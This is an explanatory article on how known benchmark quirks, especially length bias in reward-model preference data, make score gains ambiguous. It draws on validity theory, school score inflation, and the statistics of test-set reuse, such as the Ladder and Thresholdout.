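# Methods tuned to a benchmark's known quirks, and what their scores mean

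## Benchmark quirks, and why a gain on a known one is ambiguous

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models and methods. Many benchmarks have quirks, called "artifacts" in the research literature, which are regularities in the items that predict the right answer but are not part of the skill being tested. For example, if the correct option on a multiple-choice exam is usually the longest one, a student who knows nothing about the subject can still do well by picking long options.

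Researchers respond to a documented quirk with targeted interventions, which are changes to a model, its training data or its scores designed with that quirk in mind. They then rerun the benchmark and often report a higher score. This gain is ambiguous because the designers knew about the test's flaw when they built the method. A better judge, a judge rid of one bias and a judge with the opposite bias can all get the same score.

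### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from tests of reward models, which give text a numerical score. Developers use them to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The reward model learns from thousands of these pairs to score chosen responses higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake.

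The usual training recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models, counts a win whenever the chosen response gets the higher score, by any margin. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins, so random guessing scores 50%. This measure can hide how narrow a win is. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. The correct sentence gets full credit for winning by 0.01, but it loses to a longer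 version of the false sentence, which scored 4.66.

### How quirks get in, and how researchers find them

Some quirks reflect the world, and others come from how the data was collected. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a program that sorts bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. In nature, waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, so the background predicts the label everywhere. If only the waterbird photographs happened to carry a photographer's signature, the signature would also predict the label, but only in that dataset.

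Annotators' habits are a well-studied source of quirks in collected data. In SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote false sentences by adding a negation and "might be true" sentences by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Length was also a clue, since half of the sentences with twelve or more words belonged to the "might be true" class. A simple word-based classifier that never saw the original sentence got 67.0% of the labels right, whereas always guessing the most common label would have got 34.3%.

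Using language models to write the items does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in model-written items. Classifiers trained on one model's items also did much better on other models' items than on human-written ones, which suggests that items from different models share some of the same clues.

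Preference test sets also have quirks because the two responses in a pair often come from different sources. One RewardBench subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo's responses with those of Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Pairs like this are easy to make, but Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. More generally, a preference dataset can only measure preferences about things that vary within its pairs. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. One drew its responses from 21 different models, and its pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The other had a single model write four responses with "diverse values", and those differed mostly in topic.

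Deliberately designed items can also create quirks. RewardBench includes items written to fool automated judges, in which the rejected response looks polished but answers the wrong prompt. These items are useful, but on a test set made up only of them, a model could score well just by marking down polished text.

The standard way to document a quirk is to hide the part of the item that a solver ought to need. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that has three language models answer multiple-choice items without the question and flags items by majority vote. For image and video tests, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, go further and train a text-only model on the test items. They typically split the items into five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and rotate. On VSI-Bench, a video test built from templates, this training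 raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points. More than half of the test's counting questions had the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, the same procedure added nothing, although GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. That success seems to come from knowledge gained in earlier training.

Audits like these are good practice. They also hand the next method designer a precise target.

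### Length in preference data

The best-known quirk in preference data is that the longer response tends to be the chosen one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in three open datasets. The longer response was chosen in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human labels on long answers), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Later papers cite these results as a range of 56 to 63%. The pattern is similar in a newer human preference pool audited in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), where the shorter response is chosen in 40.3% of pairs, which leaves at most 59.7% for the longer.

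An average over all pairs understates the preference for longer responses when lengths differ substantially. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, another preference dataset, the longer response wins 73% of judgments in which it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training then strengthens this preference. When Singhal and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on their three datasets, the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt was between 0.55 and 0.72.

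A longer answer may well contain more of what the reader wanted, so some of the link between length and preference is legitimate, but no one has a clean way to tell how much. Because of this length confound, a preference for longer answers can look like good judgement. It helps to sort test pairs by whether length favors the chosen response. The chosen response is longer in aligned pairs, shorter in reversed pairs, and about the same length as the other response in matched pairs.

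### One change, two verdicts

In an invented example, a reward model gets 80% of aligned pairs and 50% of reversed pairs right. After its developers remove much of its length preference, it gets 68% and 66%. They then run it on two test sets without matched pairs.

| Invented example | Aligned pairs | Reversed pairs | Test set with 70% aligned | Test set with 30% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 50 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
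| After | 68 | 66 | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| Change | −12 | +16 | −3.6 | +7.6 |

The same change to the model lowers its score on one test set and raises it on the other. If a is the share of aligned pairs, the score changes by 16 − 28a points, which is zero when a is about 57%. Real datasets fall on both sides of that value. The intervention would gain 0.4 points with WebGPT's share of aligned pairs and lose 1.7 with RLCD's.

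Real judges' scores also depend on the mix of pairs. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question about an image. The models tended to pick the more informative answer even when the image contradicted it. That habit misled them in 32% of pairs on the original benchmark, where several judges scored above 65%. The researchers then dropped pairs until the habit was misleading in 50% of those left. With the same judges and the same kind of pairs, accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly above chance.

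Interventions produce the pattern too. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce its style bias and tested it on RM-Bench, which gives equal weight to aligned, matched and reversed pairs. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on the aligned pairs and 1.5 on the matched pairs but rose by 14.2 on the reversed pairs, for an overall drop of 0.4 points. Someone who reported only the reversed pairs could accurately claim a large gain, even though overall accuracy barely changed.

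### Four readings of a gain

Suppose the developers in the invented example publish only their results on the second test set, where the score rose from 59.0 to 66.6. This gain could mean at least four things.

The model may have improved at discrimination, the ability to tell better responses from worse ones apart from any effect of the quirk. Or the developers may have removed a bias without changing discrimination. They may instead have reversed the bias, so that the model now favours short responses. Or neither bias nor discrimination may have changed, and the developers tried many variants on the same items and kept the one that scored best by chance. Statisticians call the resulting inflation adaptive overfitting.

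A rough calculation separates the first three. It assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that the length preference acts as a fixed bonus in the Bradley–Terry formula. The bonus then multiplies the odds of a right choice by some factor on aligned pairs and divides them by the same factor on reversed pairs, so the geometric mean of the two odds gives the expected odds on matched pairs. The original model's odds were 4 to 1 on aligned pairs and 1 to 1 on reversed pairs. Their geometric mean is 2 to 1, which is an expected accuracy of 66.7%.

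| Invented example | Aligned pairs | Reversed pairs | Score with 30% aligned | Expected on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 | 66.7 |
| Bias removed | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Bias reversed | 50.0 | 73.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| Better discrimination, bias still there | 87.6 | 57.6 | 66.6 | 75.6 |

Three models share the score of 66.6, but one is a much better judge than the original, one is about as good and one is somewhat worse. A lucky selection would not appear in the table, because the model's true rates would still be 80 and 50.

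Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) observed the reversed case in *One Bias After Another*. They gave reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem alongside a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, did worse when it was padded, and sometimes picked a concise wrong answer over a verbose right one.

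### Three questions that separate the readings

A gain that came from lucky selection should mostly vanish on a held-out set, meaning fresh items that were built the same way but played no part in designing, tuning or selecting the method. This test can't rule out the other explanations, because new items from the same process carry the same quirk. Brown and colleagues, for example, trained a video model on 10,000 questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates but from different scenes, so the model never saw a test item. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 with the video switched off. The gain was statistically real, but most of it did not depend on the video.

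One way to interpret a gain is to test whether it holds on items where the quirk is absent or reversed. Matched pairs come closest to measuring discrimination directly. Reporting aligned and reversed pairs separately shows whether a bias has shrunk or changed sign. Reversed pairs alone cannot show this, since a model with the opposite bias scores best on them. Such items are difficult to build. Gururangan and colleagues note that after deleting every contradiction containing the word "no", the word appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new clue. They thought it might be better to balance a quirk across the labels than to delete the items that carry it.

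Another test of a gain is whether it holds in the use the score is meant to predict. People usually want a reward model to train a good chatbot or pick the best of several drafts, and a model that does one well can do the other poorly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports reward models that scored high on the benchmark and picked the best draft well, but lagged when the researchers used them for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with lower performance after RLHF. Because a gain can hold on fresh and reversed items and still fail this test, the question is one of construct validity, meaning what the evidence allows anyone to conclude from a score.

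## What validity theory says a score can support

Construct validity is an idea from psychology. An employer can check a hiring test against how well the people hired later do their jobs, but a test of anxiety has no comparable outcome to check against. Anxiety and good judgement in a reward model are both constructs, qualities that people infer from behaviour and can't observe directly.

### From a correlation to a claim

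The classic account, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures anxiety, rival explanations matter. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Further evidence can decide between these explanations. If scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then ambition is a poor explanation.

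Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relationships a nomological network. Researchers have to state it clearly enough that others can reject it. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," meaning that the evidence supports particular conclusions drawn from a score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A benchmark score alone measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions. For example, the score is enough to show that a reward model picks the labelled response in 66.6% of these pairs, but the claim that the model judges better than it used to also needs a network of such assumptions.

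Two of Cronbach and Meehl's rules apply to methods tuned to a benchmark. The first is that a test is still a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. The second is that a new way of scoring an old test needs fresh data, just as a new test would. Someone who notices a length bias in a benchmark's results and corrects the scores for length has rescored the test, so they need new pairs to confirm the correction.

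They also showed how to put rough limits on what a score measures. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit of the relevant share is 36%. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%. Anyone with scores for several dozen reward models could do the same calculation, using a measure of length preference in place of the arithmetic test.

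A test can also turn out to be better than the standard first used to check it. Early thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with people's sense of hot and cold, but today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. So a debiased reward model that disagrees with human labels isn't necessarily wrong, especially where the labels are biased towards long answers. But it needs other evidence to support it. People came to trust thermometers over touch because different observers got the same readings and because melting points came out nearly constant.

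### Separating the skill from the way of testing it

Test-takers respond to the form of a test as well as its content. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore treated every test as pairing a trait with a method. They asked for convergent evidence, meaning that different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant evidence, meaning that the test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits. Getting both requires measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

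One of their examples used 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits. Classmates rated the children, who also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The ratings seem to have captured a general impression of each child more than courtesy or honesty.

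The same design would work for reward models. The two traits could be how well a model judges factual accuracy and how well it judges instruction following. The two methods could be pairs with one response from a strong chatbot and one from a weak chatbot, and pairs in which someone has edited one response without changing its length. Researchers would score many reward models on all four combinations of trait and method. If scores for the two traits correlated on the strong-against-weak pairs, while the two measures of factual accuracy barely correlated, the benchmark would mostly be measuring how models react to that kind of pair.

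If both methods showed that a length-debiased model had improved in factual accuracy, that would be convergent evidence of better judgement. A gain on every skill that appeared only with strong-against-weak pairs would be evidence against better judgement. Pairs of responses that are equal in quality but different in length would provide discriminant evidence. If a model's benchmark score rises as the model chooses the shorter of two equally good answers more often, the score is partly measuring a preference for shorter answers.

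### Irrelevant variance and missing coverage

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two threats to construct validity, both present to some degree in most tests. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct.

Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy. A science test with difficult prose is unfairly hard for poor readers, and a multiple-choice test whose format contains clues is too easy for anyone who spots them. If a reward model scores long text higher, length makes aligned pairs too easy and reversed pairs too hard. Removing the bias should undo both effects, as it did for style in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighted model. That model's accuracy on matched pairs fell slightly, so the results give no evidence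 that its judgement improved.

Fixing one of Messick's two threats to validity can make the other worse. A benchmark made up only of pairs matched for length gives no length clue, but it also never tests whether a model can tell when extra detail is worth reading, which chatbot users have to judge constantly.

Messick warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill at explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". The dispute over whether length is part of a response's quality is of the same kind.

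### Evidence that a debiased model judges better

A network for the claim "it judges better" might include these predictions:

| Check | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of equal length | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same or falls |
| Correct answers in concise and padded versions | The model picks both versions more often than before | It picks the concise version more often and the padded one less often |
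| Choosing among several drafts with checkable answers | It picks correct drafts more often | It picks shorter drafts that are no more often correct |
| Training a chatbot with the reward model | The chatbot's answers improve | The answers only get shorter |

The predictions should be numerical. In the invented example from the previous section, expected accuracy on matched pairs is 67.0% if the bias is removed and 75.6% if discrimination improves. A result near 67% would fit the claim "we removed a bias" and count against the claim "it judges better".

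Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. For example, if accuracy on matched pairs does not rise, the model may be no better a judge, or the labels may be too noisy to show an improvement. Cronbach and Meehl also gave more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to many about similar ones, so four more benchmarks that pair a strong chatbot with a weak one would add little evidence.

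### What benchmark papers report

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how papers on language-model benchmarks handle the problem. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

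| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned abilities whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". The reviewers' answers also involved a fair amount of judgement. Two people coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review counted what papers reported, so a benchmark could still be good even if its paper never mentions validity.

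Several of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations concern known confounds. They advise designers to test side skills separately, for instance by measuring how well models handle a benchmark's strict output format on its own. Designers should also include items that probe known weaknesses, and check whether models' errors track a confound more than the intended ability. They also recommend keeping a held-out set, and warn that new techniques become tailored to a popular benchmark's task over time, even when developers act in good faith.

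Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems meant to test reasoning. Its designers saw that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather build the fix into the benchmark so that every model gets the same help, for instance by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates. A length correction inside one reward model helps only that model, and other people have to work out what its higher score means.

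### What a latent factor model adds

Comparing benchmarks usually starts with a correlation. If models that do well on one reasoning test also do well on another, both tests may measure reasoning, but the scores could also correlate because larger models do better at everything or because the two tests have the same quirk.

Latent factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities, analyse many tests at once. With one ability and scores on a standard scale, the usual equation is:

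x_ij = λ_j c_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is model i's score on benchmark j, and c_i is the model's unobserved capability. The loading λ_j is how strongly scores on benchmark j depend on that capability, and e_ij is everything else, including noise and effects specific to that benchmark.

With three benchmarks, the model can estimate how much of the variation on each one the shared capability accounts for, which no single correlation can show. Suppose the benchmarks correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The model predicts that two benchmarks correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce those figures exactly. The shared capability then accounts for 64% of the variation on the best benchmark (0.8 squared) and 36% on the worst (0.6 squared). Adding a fourth benchmark makes it possible to test the assumption of a single ability, because the products of the loadings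 may then fail to match the correlations.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by one of Bean's co-authors, argues that this approach goes wrong for language models. Model size predicts performance so strongly that the estimated "capability" is often a proxy for the number of parameters. Observational scaling laws, a rival technique from computer science, compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and use them to predict performance on new tasks. They ignore measurement error, so they overfit the benchmarks they were fitted to. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, model size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some error.

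Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The combined model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it lacked the dominant factor that had seemed to stand for model size. The combined model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach. This is decent evidence that the estimated capabilities are more than a summary of the benchmarks used to fit the model.

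The equation also suggests a check on tuned methods. A method that fits one benchmark's quirks should produce a large positive e_ij there, meaning a score well above what the model's other results predict. But a real improvement in a narrow skill that only one benchmark covers would look the same. The check would also miss a tendency to write long answers if every benchmark in the collection rewards them, because that tendency would become part of c_i and be counted as capability.

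### Score inflation in schools

Schools have faced a version of this problem. When officials judge schools by test scores, the scores often rise faster than pupils' knowledge. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has studied this score inflation for decades, and *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, still lists it among the unintended consequences of using tests to hold schools accountable.

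In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to an opinion poll, because a small sample of questions stands for a large body of knowledge. A politician who courted only the people in the polling sample would do well in the poll but gain few votes.

Koretz distinguishes three ways scores can rise. Pupils may learn more of the whole subject, which is a real gain. Teachers may reallocate effort, spending more time on what the test covers and less on the rest. Pupils then know the tested material better, but the score overstates their knowledge of the subject if the neglected material also matters. This can happen even when every question on the test is good. Teachers may also coach pupils on incidental features of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Tes, an education magazine, explains Koretz's view that coaching inflates scores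 if pupils would do worse once those features changed.

Real learning, reallocation and coaching have rough equivalents in reward models. Getting better at telling good responses from bad ones corresponds to real learning. A developer who adds training data in the categories that a benchmark covers most heavily is reallocating effort. Marking down long responses because they are the losing ones in a benchmark's trick items is coaching.

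Koretz detects inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports one from a large, poor urban school district. The district had used a commercial test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, so 4.3 is typical of pupils three months into fourth grade.

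| Maths test | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, as an audit | 3.83 |
| The same audit results on newer norms | 3.7 |

The district's official scores fell when the test changed and then recovered. But by 1990 its pupils did worse on the old test than pupils had four years earlier. With comparable norms, the audit score was about six months below the official one. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. They used results from two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. In maths, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on this test than on Test B.

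Lower effort on tests that didn't count probably doesn't explain the gap. To check, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same design, and the median in maths was at the 78th percentile on both forms. A parallel form is the school equivalent of an AI benchmark's held-out set built in the same way as the original. It revealed no inflation, and only tests with a different design did.

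The evidence is preliminary and covers one grade in one district. In reading, the median school did about equally well on Test B and the audit in 1990 once the norms were comparable. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, disputes that high stakes cause inflation and points to other factors, such as lax security and cheating by teachers. It also objects that the 1991 study did not name the district or its tests.

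Larger comparisons find very different amounts of inflation. Education Week (2008) reported that fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, while scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with lower stakes, slipped slightly. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) used data from across the country for 2009 to 2024 and found that state tests showed more progress than the federal one by an average of only 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The state and federal trends correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83. Some of the gap may come from differences in the material the tests cover rather than from inflation.

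### Where the school comparison works

Tuned models resemble coached pupils in the ways that matter most for interpreting a score. The test is a small sample with a predictable design, and people who want a higher score have studied it. The same remedy applies, since an audit for a reward model would test the same skill but change incidental features, such as which response is longer.

Auditing a model is easier than auditing children's test scores. Developers can freeze a reward model and run it on any number of tests without fatigue or practice affecting its scores. They can also run the versions from before and after the intervention on identical items, whereas Koretz and colleagues had to compare different groups of children.

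A coach teaches pupils to use a clue, whereas a developer who debiases a reward model is usually trying to stop it from using one. Debiasing can therefore be a real improvement even when it targets a known flaw. It becomes coaching when the correction goes too far and the model starts to use the opposite clue, as with the newer reward models that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found to favour concise wrong answers. The idea of reallocation also applies less well to reward models, because time spent teaching one topic is taken from others, but a change to a reward model need not make it worse at anything.

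### Benchmarks that only need to rank

Much of machine learning has progressed without validity theory. Researchers rank methods on a shared test and keep the winners. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) acknowledges the flaws in this practice, including models that exploit quirks in the data and scores that misrepresent what models can do. But he thinks the rankings hold up despite many of these flaws.

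The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s. Accuracy varies a lot even between similar datasets, but the models' ranking mostly stays the same, including on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an overview of research in Hardt's department, treats it as an open question why rankings stay mostly the same when researchers reuse the same tests so heavily.

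This is a reasonable position, and it requires less of a benchmark than a claim about judgement does. A developer choosing between two reward models may only want to know which one will train the better chatbot. Cronbach and Meehl called this kind of use predictive validity, and noted that an employer who uses a block-sorting test doesn't care about blocks. No one has to settle what good judgement is, as long as the benchmark ranks reward models in the same order as their performance in use.

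Targeted interventions make that condition harder to meet. In the invented example, whether the debiased model ranks above or below the original depends on the mix of aligned and reversed pairs. A higher score doesn't guarantee better results in use either, since among top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to do worse after RLHF.

ImageNot trained each model design from scratch on the new data instead of reusing already trained models, so it showed only that the ranking of the designs carried over. An equivalent test of a length-debiasing method would keep its settings fixed, apply it to new preference data and check whether it still beats an ordinary reward model when the mix of lengths changes.

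## What statistics says about reusing a test set

Lucky selection is the only explanation for a gain on a known quirk that statisticians can quantify. A test set is a sample from the population of items that the same process could have produced, and a model's true accuracy is its accuracy on that population. A model's score on the test set differs from its true accuracy by luck, and the size of the difference depends on the number of items, the number of models, and above all whether earlier scores influenced later models.

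### Models chosen before anyone sees a score

For one model, the limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If nobody used the n test items to choose the model, its score misses its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With k such models, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large, a step that statisticians call the union bound. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives:

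ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 test items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 4.3 points of the truth for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000. Testing many models adds little to the possible error, as long as the developers choose all of them before testing any.

If the developers in the invented example had fixed 100 variants in advance and tested them on 1,000 pairs, luck would be a poor explanation for the whole gain from 59.0 to 66.6. A variant with a true accuracy of 59.0 would have to score 7.6 points above it by chance.

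### How feedback breaks the bound

Developers usually test a variant and use its score to decide what to try next. The next model then depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. This can happen even if the answers stay secret and developers see only total scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how large the damage can be with an attack that requires no skill at the task. They had in mind competitions like those on Kaggle, a platform where participants submit lists of answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A slight variation on their attack works as follows on a test of 1,000 two-choice items, such as preference pairs:

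1. Submit 400 lists of random answers. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but a typical score is 1 or 2 points above or below that.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%. The lists now average about 51.3% on the test set.
3. Build a final list by taking the majority answer of the 400 lists on each item.

On an average item, about 205 of the 400 votes are now right, with a standard deviation of about 10. The majority is right whenever that number exceeds 200, so the final list scores about 69% on the test set. On fresh items the votes are still coin flips, and its accuracy is 50%.

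For 401 lists fixed in advance, the bound would have limited the error to 7.0 points, but the attack produces an error of 19 points. The luckiest of the 400 random lists would have scored only about 55%. Most of the error comes from combining many small chance deviations, each revealed by a published score.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that scored below half instead of reversing them, which gives about 64% by the same calculation. They proved that the attack's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n). In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The attack inflated the leaderboard score, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

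The bound fails because each possible history of scores could lead to a different final list. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so 400 scores allow 1,001^400 histories. The union bound still holds if k counts every list the participant might have submitted, but ε then exceeds 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out.

A developer who debiases a reward model by trying dozens of small changes, keeping those that raise the score and combining them is following a milder version of the steps used with random answers.

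### Leaderboards that reveal less

The obvious remedy is to tell participants less about the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout" on this principle in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They had begun the formal study of the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a training set that developers can use freely and a holdout set that they can reach only through the algorithm. Its operator sets a threshold and a budget. For each model that a developer asks about, the algorithm does the following:

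1. It computes the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise, and lowers the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, suppose the threshold is 5 points. If a model scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the holdout, its developer is told 72% and learns only that the two scores are close. If a later version scores 80% and 71%, the developer is told a number near 71%, and the budget shrinks. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a published result. It keeps the developer from learning much about individual holdout items, and therefore from fitting a model to them.

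For a fixed accuracy, the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget, but the constants are large. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof, about 1.4 million items are enough to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence on a budget of one. This covers the worst case, so smaller sets may work in practice, but the proof guarantees little for a benchmark with a thousand items.

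Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under standard assumptions, no computationally efficient method can use n test items to accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions. The number of items needed to answer k such questions therefore grows at least with √k. Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a leaderboard needs.

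Their Ladder algorithm does this with a fixed step size. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than one step, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to the nearest whole number of steps. Otherwise it keeps showing the old best score. With steps of 2 points, a first submission at 60.3% appears as 60%. A second at 61.4% leaves the published score at 60%, so its developer can't tell whether it was better or worse than the first. A third at 62.9% appears as 62%.

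Scores can't exceed 100%, so there can be only about 50 such updates however many models people submit. For 400 submissions, this reduces the number of possible histories from about 2^4,000, when the leaderboard publishes every score, to at most about 2^330 with steps of 5 points. The union bound becomes useful again once the test set is large enough.

| What the leaderboard publishes | Growth in the number of items needed for k submissions |
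|---|---|
| Any scores, with all models fixed in advance | log k |
| The exact score of every adaptive submission | k, apart from logarithmic factors |
| A protected, noisy score for every adaptive submission | √k |
| Only clear new records (the Ladder) | log k |

The Ladder's guarantee is also loose at ordinary benchmark sizes. For 1,000 items and 400 submissions, it allows errors of more than 30 points whatever the step size. Blum and Hardt got more encouraging results in experiments with a version that sets its own step and updates only when an improvement exceeds one standard error. They strengthened the attack by combining only the lists that set new records, but only about 6 or 7 records are expected among 400 random lists, so the attack had few lists to combine. It inflated the score no more than the luckiest single random list would have.

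Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle competition of 1,785 submissions with the Ladder and got almost the same rankings as the original. This shows that the Ladder did little harm, but it is a weak test of whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

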